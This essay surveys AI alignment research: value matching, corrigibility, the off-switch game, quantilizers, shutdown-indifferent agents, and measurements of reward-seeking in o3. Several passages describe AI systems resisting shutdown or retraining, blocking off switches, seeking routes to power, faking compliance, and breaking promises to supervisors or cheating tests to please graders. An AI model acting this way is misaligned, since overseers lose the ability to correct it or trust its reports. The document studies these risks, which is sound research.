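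A more demanding standard is considered preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A looser one is a shared outlook, meaning that the agent would care about the same kinds of things as people and respond to the same kinds of reasons. Two friends can share an outlook but vote differently, and such an agent might similarly reach conclusions that nobody holds today. Not everyone would welcome that. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts those who think a great future must have recognisably human values with those who think its values must be radically different from ours.

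### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on people's considered preferences. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

If Fred knew more, he would know which box to ask for. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks could more easily see a simpler way if they thought faster. In another example, Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he were the person he wishes to be, he would feel less hatred and be horrified by the plan, so the AI would not count the murder among his wishes.

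The AI would weigh how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, our distant future selves would probably put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes were too hard to predict, a young AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

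The proposal doesn't fail just because people disagree about many things. Arbital suggests that nearly everyone might agree, on reflection, that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but not on the best pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the first outcome and let people choose their own toppings. Ruling out extinction may therefore take very little agreement, far less than choosing the best possible future would.

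### Why an AI with the right values might take control

Coherent extrapolated volition is a goal for a sovereign AI, one that people trust to shape the future by its own values without accepting correction. *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts a sovereign AI with a corrigible one, which would accept correction without sharing our values.

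A sovereign AI would not necessarily let people switch it off. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the two approaches, explains that such an AI would agree only if the best version of those people really wanted it to shut down, in which case it would already have destroyed itself. Even an AI with exactly the right values might therefore resist if it expected people to build something worse, just as the agent that wanted only to end disease and poverty had a reason to take over. Its refusal would look the same to people as a refusal by an AI with terrible values.

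An agent whose values match human values would be less likely to rule people without their consent, because self-government is itself a human value, but it still might. Most people accept some coercion to prevent a disaster, such as quarantine during an epidemic, and an agent that agreed with them might take control to stop someone from building a dangerous rival. People would then be disempowered, but if the agent's values were right, the result would not be an existential catastrophe.

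Nobody seems close to building a capable agent whose values match ours. MIRI considers it unworkable to start with a sovereign AI, because human values are too complicated to teach correctly on the first try. Arbital also recommends starting with an AI that does limited tasks, since even phrases such as "know more" are hard to define. It is more practical to ask what would happen if an AI's values were close to ours but not exactly right.

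### Whether minds converge on reflection

Slightly wrong starting values would matter less if reflection led different minds to the same values. Capable minds tend to converge on facts, but MIRI points out that failed predictions correct false beliefs and nothing similar corrects a mind's final goals. Two capable minds can therefore be expected to agree on how to build a bridge, but not necessarily on whether to build it.

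Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers whether people themselves would converge if they had superintelligent advisers. There is some reason to hope they would. People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many moral disputes turn out to be about facts, which better advice could settle.

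Forethought doubts that this would be enough. Health is useful for almost any kind of life, so people can agree on its importance without agreeing on what makes a life good. Once everyone is healthy and rich, they may have to choose between lives of intense pleasure and lives in which people get what they want, and the best examples of each might look very different. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their values may be similar now but could diverge as they reflect more. Similarly, two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but could be 200 miles apart after each has walked 100 miles.

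Past moral progress is also weak evidence of convergence, since people judge it by modern values. Some agreement results from pressure rather than reflection. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Objective moral truths might help values converge, since advisers could discover them. But people might avoid learning truths that demanded too much of them, or believe them but not act on them. If there are no such truths, convergence depends on people starting with similar values and reflecting in similar ways. Even two people who think only pleasure matters would have to agree on which of a vast number of possible experiences is best.

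Carlsmith calls the idea that humans would converge if they reflected "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended". Assuming that an AI would converge with us is riskier still, since it doesn't share our bodies or upbringing. Reflection would probably correct some of the AI's mistakes, but that is not a good reason to give it power before it has the right values.

### Whether a broad range of values would be good enough

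Even if minds don't converge, many different values might lead to good futures. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people are free and wonderfully happy, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer little. The essay compares this utopia with the best future humanity could realistically achieve, and calls a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as that best future.

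The common-sense utopia passes this test on easygoing moral views, but on fussy ones it could lose most of its possible value through a single flaw. The society might stay in one solar system when it could have filled a galaxy, treat digital minds badly, or fill the world with pleasure when friendship and knowledge matter more.

The answer depends partly on how the features of a good future combine to determine its value. Suppose there are five such features and a future scores 80 percent on each. Its value is 80 percent of the maximum if the scores are averaged, but about 33 percent if they are multiplied. Forethought favours a view closer to multiplication, which fits the claim that value is fragile.

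The essay measures value by which gambles one would accept. If the best future is more than twice as good as the common-sense utopia, one should prefer a coin toss between the best future and extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would refuse that gamble, and Forethought admits that its view isn't intuitively obvious. It still concludes that the easygoing view is probably wrong, because it is hard to state a plausible moral theory on which a mostly great future is easy to reach. But refusing the gamble seems reasonable, and anyone who refuses it has some reason to think that a fairly broad range of AI values would be good enough, provided those values included people's survival and freedom.

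A fussy view also makes a human-run future look worse. According to Forethought, MacAskill expects the future to achieve only about 5 to 10 percent of its possible value if humanity survives. An AI whose values led to 5 percent of that possible value would therefore do about as well as we would. Anyone arguing that losing control to it would be a disaster has to compare its future with the one people would actually create, not with the best one imaginable.

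Agents with different values might also share the future. If one group wants a common-sense utopia and another wants as much happiness as possible, the first could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought notes that sharing can be harder when values are similar. In its example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, so each may gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares about the environment. An AI with nearly human values might want the same resources as people for slightly different purposes. An AI with very different values might be easier to share with, but it would have less reason to care whether people survived to trade with it.

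### What language models know about human values

Language models learn a lot about human values before their developers train them for any particular job. By predicting human writing, a model learns how people use words such as "harm" and "fair". Developers then have to get it to act on concepts it already has, which looks easier than defining those concepts mathematically.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), make a related argument about language agents. A language agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as readable sentences. They compare language agents with an earlier system that researchers tried to train to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The researchers rewarded the system for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to turn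 the brick upside down. They argue that one could tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and the model's common sense would rule out the trick.

They also think that readable plans would make dangerous agents easier to detect and stop. To illustrate how much difference all this could make, they adjust Carlsmith's estimates in two ways, assuming that people build highly capable AI:

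| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is difficult | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| This disempowers humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The weakness of these reductions is that they all assume the written goals reflect what drives the agent. If there is a 20 percent chance that the written goals don't, and Carlsmith's 10 percent applies in that case, the overall risk is still about 2 percent, even with the large reductions.

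A model can also understand a value without being motivated by it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions. It explained how to steal without getting caught, apparently because it had learned to be helpful regardless of harm. MIRI makes a similar point about people. Evolution selected our ancestors for having surviving descendants, but people don't explicitly pursue that goal, and many use contraception.

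That comparison isn't exact, because our ancestors had desires long before anyone understood evolution, whereas a language model knows about human values before anyone trains it to pursue goals. The training might make use of that knowledge, but it might also teach the model to say what its trainers like to hear, since that requires the same knowledge.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the worry that an advanced model might have goals of its own. They reply that the model wouldn't know it was controlling an agent, and that it could carry out a long-term plan only by leaving notes in a memory that people can read. As they expected, agents based on language models have since become common. But developers now often train models specifically to act as agents, partly by rewarding success, and tell them which tools they control. So the first reply no longer applies to such systems, and rewarding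 success brings back the kind of problem that the Lego example was meant to avoid.

Readable reasoning is also less reassuring if it leaves out what led to a decision. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes favoured an answer hinted at in the question, then justified it without mentioning the hint. They could not reproduce this with GPT-4. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still consider it uncertain how accurately written reasoning reflects a model's internal processes. They add that a tiny amount of further training can remove the good behaviour developers have instilled. The evidence gives good reason to think that matching an AI's values to human values is easier than it once seemed, but not that anyone has done it.

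### Whose values an AI should match

An AI can't match everyone's values where people disagree. Coherent extrapolated volition gives everyone a say, which is a problem when some people want to harm others. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one method of combining people's wishes. Under this method, everyone negotiates, knowing that one person chosen at random will decide everything if they fail to agree.

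Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99 percent would all create heaven, the expected result of failing to agree is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse for the majority than getting nothing, so they would do better to give the 1 percent all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create hell. An AI could therefore count everyone's wishes and still produce a terrible result if it combined them badly.

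More obviously, an AI that matches the values of only a few people might help them take over the world. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) poses this risk, while misaligned AGI might take over for itself. They use AGI to mean AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people. People can't rely on a system they can't control to carry out a coup, so alignment may make a takeover by AI less likely but a takeover by a small group more likely.

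They don't think this trade-off is inevitable. An AI that takes into account the interests of everyone who matters morally would have nobody to exploit on others' behalf. Partial alignment might also prevent a takeover without making the AI reliable enough to help with complicated crimes. But it could instead leave the risk of takeover high while making the AI obedient enough to help with a single catastrophic attack.

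They think that, in practice, several current alignment methods probably make misuse easier. Training that makes a model more helpful and honest also makes it more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. A model's designers, or anyone who steals it, can misuse it even more easily, because they can retrain a well-behaved model to serve their own ends.

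The philosopher Inchul Yum concludes from dangers of this kind that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that one has to compare the risks with and without alignment work. Some of the harms on Yum's list, such as wider surveillance, are likely either way, and the list omits a misalignment catastrophe. Yum's examples of misalignment are mostly harmless, such as a virtual assistant giving unhelpful answers about where to find cheese, and don't show what a capable agent with the wrong goals would do.

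Suppose alignment work lowers the risk of an AI takeover from 20 to 5 percent and raises the risk of catastrophic misuse from 2 to 10 percent. If the two can't both happen, the total risk falls from 22 to 15 percent. If the risk of misuse rises to 20 percent instead, the total rises to 25 percent. Kirk-Giannini's comparison is the right one, but nobody knows the real figures.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some measures would reduce both dangers, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm. Letting anyone download powerful models is harder to judge, because it gives more people the chance to misuse them, but restricting access concentrates power.

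Misuse is mainly a danger with AI that obeys its users or serves a small group. An agent that shared the values of humanity as a whole would refuse to help a tyrant, and if it were capable enough, it could probably resist being forced. But resisting might require it to disobey its designers and stop them from retraining it. An agent with slightly wrong values would resist in the same way, so its designers could not correct its mistakes.

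### Whether humans are aligned with one another

In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) imagine a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who agree about policy today. If AI gave one of them unlimited power, the others might regard the resulting future as a catastrophe. One reply Grace and Young mention is that human values may turn out to be similar after long reflection. Another is that the argument applies to anything that gives people more power, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous.

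Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future include endless repetition and pleasant illusions. Carlsmith objects that some of his own friends would be happy with either. If they still felt this way after reflection, they would count as paperclip maximizers by Yudkowsky's standard. A person's values can also change slightly after reading a book or falling in love, so a strict enough standard would rule out trusting even one's future self.

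Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create something far better than paperclips. He also points out that people have never relied on shared values alone to live together, since they also rely on laws and rival powers to limit what anyone can do.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that if every powerful newcomer with different values made us worse off, population growth would too. But the commenter doubts that people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of power. This is a good objection to the idea that different values are dangerous in themselves, but it is less reassuring about AI systems that could overpower everyone else.

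## Capable agents that accept correction without sharing human values

People with different values can live together partly because they can stop one another when someone goes too far. A capable AI with flawed values might likewise be safe if it lets people stop it. Soares and colleagues called such agents corrigible in 2015. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they wanted an agent to tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures, and stay correctable as it developed.

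An agent could accept correction and still want something quite different from what people want. If developers could reliably build such agents at every level of capability, misalignment would not necessarily lead to catastrophe.

### Why flawed values might be safe enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that today's training methods produce AI systems with a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on such drives would create a world people would find worthless.

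Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that the drives of AI systems may well be alien, and he grants value fragility for the sake of argument. He concludes that nobody should use today's methods to build a sovereign AI. But he thinks people could aim for something easier, an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue. Going rogue includes resisting shutdown or retraining as well as taking over the world.

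Carlsmith thinks this easier aim leaves more room for error, and he compares it to recognising cats. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would, but still label ordinary photographs well enough to be useful. Producing the most catlike image possible would test their concept of a cat much more severely. Refusing to go rogue is more like labelling photographs, because the AI only has to recognise and reject forbidden options, not find the most obedient action imaginable.

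He also imagines two AI systems that behave honestly throughout training. One cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that happened to recommend the same behaviour. The second system may still be honest when it matters, just as two people can disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched cases and both tell the truth at work. If the difference does affect its behaviour, the system might make an odd statement rather than try to seize power. A slightly wrong long-term goal is more dangerous because it still gives an agent a reason to seek power.

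Carlsmith observes that people have argued for the fragility of value but not for the fragility of corrigibility. That second argument would have to show that slightly different motives that produced identical behaviour in training would probably lead to catastrophic power-seeking later. He is right that Yudkowsky and Soares need such an argument to justify their confidence. But its absence is not evidence that corrigibility is robust, and anyone who wants to deploy a very powerful agent needs that evidence.

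### Rules about actions and goals about outcomes

Carlsmith has in mind motives that are rules about what to do, rather than goals for how the world should turn out. Suppose an agent will end up telling five lies later unless it tells one now. An agent whose goal was to minimize its lies would lie now, while an agent with a rule against lying would tell the truth, because its rule applies only to the action it is choosing now.

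The same distinction applies to obedience. Suppose an agent expects to receive another thousand instructions, and its operator now tells it to shut down. If its goal is to obey as many instructions as possible, it should disobey this one so that it can obey the rest. If it chooses each action only by whether that action follows its instructions, it should shut down.

An agent that pursues a goal only because it was instructed to could still do long-term work. If it were told to increase a company's profits over ten years, it would plan ten years ahead because the instruction requires it. If the company cancelled the project, the agent would have no reason of its own to continue. Whether training would produce this attitude or an attachment to the profits themselves is much less certain.

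### The off-switch game

An agent might also accept correction because it thinks people know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. Any outcome in which the robot is off has a value of 0.

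Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If the human always judges correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Deferring to her is therefore worth:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by leaving its off switch alone and deferring to a human who judges perfectly. It does better whenever it thinks its planned action could turn out either good or bad.

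Real people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong verdict at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

The mistakes a robot should tolerate also depend on how sure it is of its own judgement:

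| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | Never better |

In the last row, deferring to a perfect judge is also worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by deferring. If there is any chance that the human will make a mistake, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

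Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. It is serious for a capable agent, which would keep learning about people and become more confident. Carlsmith adds that an uncertain agent would have a reason to settle its doubts in ways people might not welcome, such as scanning someone's brain. If the agent learned the right values, its refusal to defer might do little harm. But if its model of human values left out the right ones, it could become confident in wrong ones and stop accepting correction.

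Designers could keep the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Sharing information doesn't reliably help either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't, giving either of them more information can make the AI either more or less likely to defer.

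The off-switch game also assumes that the robot wants to do what is best for the human. A paperclip maximizer would learn nothing about paperclips from a person's disapproval. The game shows how an agent with the right aim and incomplete knowledge could accept correction, but it offers little protection against an agent with the wrong aim.

### Choosing among good options instead of the best

Mild optimization could make an agent with the wrong objective less dangerous even if it never accepted correction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces a proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. Its example is a maximizer told to win money on the stock market, whose objective gives no weight to avoiding a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base policy, such as the range of actions a human trader might take. It ranks these actions by its objective, keeps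 the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the base policy.

Suppose a human trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the one that earns the most money would crash the market. The trader picks that plan one time in 1,000, and a maximizer always picks it. A quantilizer that chooses at random from the top 10 percent picks it one time in 100.

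No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If harm is never negative, it follows that:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base policy

With q at 10 percent, the quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm on average as the trader, even if the designer doesn't know which plans are harmful. This bound is numerical, whereas the Goldilocks theorem of Marklund and colleagues leaves open how much optimization is too much.

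But the guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. If an ordinary trader would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 percent might cause one in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster could reach 63 percent.

The bound also limits the quantilizer's capability. If a person would hit on a cure for some disease once in a billion attempts, the same quantilizer would find it at most once in ten million. *Explained simply*, an introduction to the idea, notes that one can adjust the fraction to get more capability at more risk. People who want AI to do what no human could would have to make the fraction very small, which would largely remove the protection. Quantilizers look more useful for doing familiar work well.

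### Why it is hard to make an agent indifferent to shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for less than full corrigibility. He wants an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show why even this is difficult.

Suppose an agent expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps running and 40 if someone presses its shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50 percent chance someone will press it, so the agent expects to make 70 paperclips. By interfering, it could lower that chance to 10 percent and expect to make 94. It would therefore interfere even if doing so meant making 23 fewer paperclips.

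Thornley's first theorem generalizes this case. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed will try to keep it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed.

A designer might try to remove the agent's preference for staying on by crediting it with 60 extra paperclips whenever it shuts down, so that both outcomes are worth 100. But if a better machine raised the agent's expected output to 101, it would prefer to stay on, and if a breakdown lowered it to 99, it would prefer to be shut down. Thornley's second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference one way or the other. According to the third, patient agents will accept losses now to control the button later, and the patience that makes an agent useful for long projects also increases the losses it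 will accept.

Thorstad objects to one of the conditions, which requires the agent to care only about the results and not about whether it interferes with the button. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something revolting it has found but drops it when he asks. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. An urgent request would also be evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Thorstad grants that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, but he says it won't kill him.

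This is a good objection to the idea that every imperfectly aligned agent would resist shutdown. But it requires the agent to care at least somewhat about people's wishes, and Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if training fails to make the agent care.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The agent in the paperclip example has complete preferences. Given any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent, in which case it would prefer whichever option was made even slightly better. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that preferences can be incomplete. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

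Thornley proposes training an agent to have preferences only between outcomes in which people shut it down after the same length of time. The agent would have no preference between an earlier shutdown and a later one, however good either outcome became, and would choose between them at random. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility as if it couldn't affect when shutdown happens.

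Suppose it can spend one paperclip's worth of resources on blocking the button:

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Chance that shutdown comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| Block the button | 9 | 99 | 90% |

An ordinary maximizer expects to make 55 paperclips if it leaves the shutdown button alone and 90 if it blocks the button, so it blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares the two choices separately for each length of time it might run. Whether shutdown comes early or late, it would make one fewer paperclip by blocking the button, so it leaves the button alone. It is a clear example of a misaligned agent that would let people stop it, since it cares only about paperclips.

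To train such agents, developers would lower the reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time before shutdown. Thornley thinks this is easier than teaching human values, because choosing at random is a much simpler pattern. Early evidence is encouraging. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested agents trained this way in unfamiliar environments and found them significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down.

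The proposal gives the agent no reason to refuse a way of blocking the button that takes no time or effort, though interference will usually take some. It also doesn't make the agent accept changes to its goals, and it doesn't remove every motive for taking control. If seizing people's steel would let the agent make more paperclips no matter how long it ran, the agent would still have a reason to seize the steel, and people would have to notice and press the button before it had done too much damage.

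Such an agent might also build other agents that do resist shutdown. *Can we prevent such an agent from having a preference to create agents that do resist shutdown?* argues that exact copies would be as neutral as the original. Making a different but equally capable agent would probably require a new training process, which people could watch for. The original agent would also face an alignment problem of its own. These obstacles make the danger less likely, but a very capable agent might be better at solving its alignment problem than people are at solving theirs.

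Thorstad's main complaint is about usefulness. Researchers tested the training method in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to gain more time. If a short life yields one coin and a long life yields 100, an ordinary agent chooses the long life. Thornley's agent picks each length half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, yet it scores perfectly on the researchers' measure of usefulness, which compares it only with the best result for each length. Thorstad notes that the loss relative to an ordinary agent has no upper limit.

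Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The loss would matter less if people decided how long an agent should run and gave it the time it needed. It would matter more for an agent that had to keep itself running, for example by recharging its own batteries.

### Getting around the rules

Carlsmith's proposal faces a difficulty that Thornley's was partly designed to avoid. An agent pursuing a long-term goal within a set of rules has a reason to look for gaps in the rules. This is the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour again, and it gets worse as agents become more capable and find more gaps.

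The more routes to control an agent has, the more likely it is that at least one breaks none of the rules the agent follows. Suppose each route has a 99 percent chance of breaking some rule, independently of the others. With five routes, the chance that at least one breaks no rule is about 5 percent. With a thousand routes, at least one almost certainly breaks none.

Carlsmith accepts that if there are enough routes to power, this objection applies even to an agent as scrupulous as the best human being, since it could find a way to take over without breaking any of its principles. He replies that people can also close routes from the outside, through security and monitoring. They could also give broader instructions, perhaps just telling the agent to behave corrigibly, and use other AI systems to help find the gaps. This seems a good answer for an agent that has only a few difficult routes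 to power. The answer depends on the agent understanding and caring about the purpose of the rules if it could take over in many ways.

The rules must also have the right weight. Suppose an agent assigns a penalty of 50 points to a lie. It will lie to gain control of the world if control is worth 100. If its designers raise the penalty to 10,000, it may refuse to give a weather forecast worth 5 points, because a 1 percent chance that the forecast counts as a lie carries an expected penalty of 100. An absolute ban would make it refuse even more often. Carlsmith therefore favours strong but limited weights, though he admits they need careful balancing.

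A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks this approach sets up the wrong kind of agent. The commenter argues that corrigibility originally meant having no such conflict between an agent's plans and its restraints. In the commenter's view, training will mostly reward finished tasks, so the agent will plan to finish them and treat an operator who wants to stop it as an obstacle. The commenter would prefer an agent whose central aim was to empower the people in charge of it, since following their instructions and leaving them in control would then be part of that aim.

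That would remove the conflict if developers could instil the aim precisely. But an agent that worked very hard toward a slightly wrong idea of empowerment could bring back the problems of value fragility. The commenter hopes that an agent with roughly the right aim would want to improve it. This is possible but unproven.

### Whether coherence would erode the rules

Another objection is that following rules is a kind of incoherence that advanced agents would outgrow. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each trade and end up with the item they started with and less money. Yudkowsky and others have used such "money pumps" to argue that powerful agents will behave as though they were maximizing one consistent utility function.

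Carlsmith doubts that this tells us much about real agents. An agent with a rule against lying can have consistent preferences at any given moment. On Monday it cares about not lying on Monday, and on Tuesday it cares about not lying on Tuesday. One can describe this as a utility function that changes over time, and the theorems don't involve time. He adds that even if such an agent sometimes loses out, it may lose too little to matter. People who want to succeed usually gain more from exercise or a course in public speaking than from making their preferences consistent.

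Thornley's agents look more vulnerable, because their preferences are incomplete. In the ice cream example, someone who has mint with chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint. They would have no preference against either swap but would end up with something worse than they started with. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by sticking to a plan, such as never accepting plain mint after giving up mint with chips. Some philosophers call sticking to such a plan irrational, but Thornley's argument only requires it to be possible.

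These replies seem sufficient against the abstract argument, but Carlsmith takes a more practical worry seriously. An agent that can't break the law will find it harder to make money than one that can, at least where breaking it would go unpunished. If developers reward profit and don't notice every offence, training will favour agents whose rules are weaker or easier to evade. The danger then comes from the rewards, and no theorem about coherence guarantees that the rules will erode. Better monitoring could reduce the danger, but developers may not pay for it.

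Carlsmith mentions a vaguer form of the concern, that advanced minds may tend to want to act for themselves rather than spend their existence obeying others. He thinks this mostly restates instrumental convergence, so it adds little unless someone can explain where else the tendency would come from.

### From safe situations to dangerous ones

Training an agent in situations where it has a real chance of taking over would risk catastrophe, so developers must train it in safe situations and need its good behaviour to carry over to the dangerous ones. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith divides this task into four steps. Developers must get the agent to follow instructions where failure is safe, make sure it isn't faking its compliance, learn how its behaviour carries over to dangerous situations, and give it instructions there that rule out going rogue.

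Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI's trained acceptance of correction will not carry over to superintelligence. They argue that today's systems only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it would have many more options.

Thorstad discusses a formal version of this worry by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They suppose that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. They then swap rewards, as Turner and colleagues did, and conclude that the agent is very unlikely to shut down in a new situation with many ways of staying on.

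Thorstad answers that a person who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal one, because they have learned what stealing is. Language models also learn general concepts, so a model that wouldn't steal an ordinary snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. He is right that the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible. But an opportunity to take over differs from ordinary temptations in more important ways than an albino snake differs from an ordinary one, and an agent may have learned to obey only while people can check on it.

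Carlsmith thinks the change of situation could be smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares assume. Developers could increase an agent's capability only while it has no way to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at that level before trusting it with more. The agent would not suddenly become more intelligent after training. This would help, but developers would need to know which options an agent has, and the record of AI hacking makes it hard to assume they would.

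The comparison with cat pictures also fails if the agent is pretending, since no image classifier behaves well in order to mislead its makers. A commenter on the essay points out that an agent caring only about reward would work well until it could escape its overseers' control. Carlsmith is very worried about such deception and doesn't claim that his argument addresses it.

If nobody is being deceived, how reliable an agent has to be depends on what a failure would do. Agents that follow their instructions in 99.9 percent of a million dangerous situations will still fail a thousand times. People might cope with that if most of the failures are merely strange behaviour and thousands of other agents are available to help put things right. But 99.9 percent is far too low if a single failure could hand over control of the world.

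Carlsmith's optimism is mainly about agents of intermediate capability. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AI systems turning down chances to gain power when they are smarter than people and have alien drives. He hopes that less capable systems, about as obedient as today's chatbots, will do enough safety research to find a better method before anyone builds a superintelligence. For that to work, developers would have to delay building one long enough to use the research.

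## How misaligned AI systems have behaved so far

Developers already deploy AI systems that are misaligned to some degree. Studying how these systems behave can show which goals training tends to produce, whether agents use harmful means when something blocks them, and how well people notice and correct misalignment. It can't show what an agent would choose if it had an easy way to take control of the world, because no system has had one yet.

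### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so developers can't tell them apart with ordinary tests.

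Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another copy got documents with the two preferences exchanged. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often they broke it:

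| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but its honesty depended much more on that belief than the earlier version's did.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with trivial preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided increasingly with the grader during training. When the documents described two other authorities with conflicting preferences, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little. So the training seems to have made them more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authorities in general. In another model, gpt-oss-120b,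 training that taught it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

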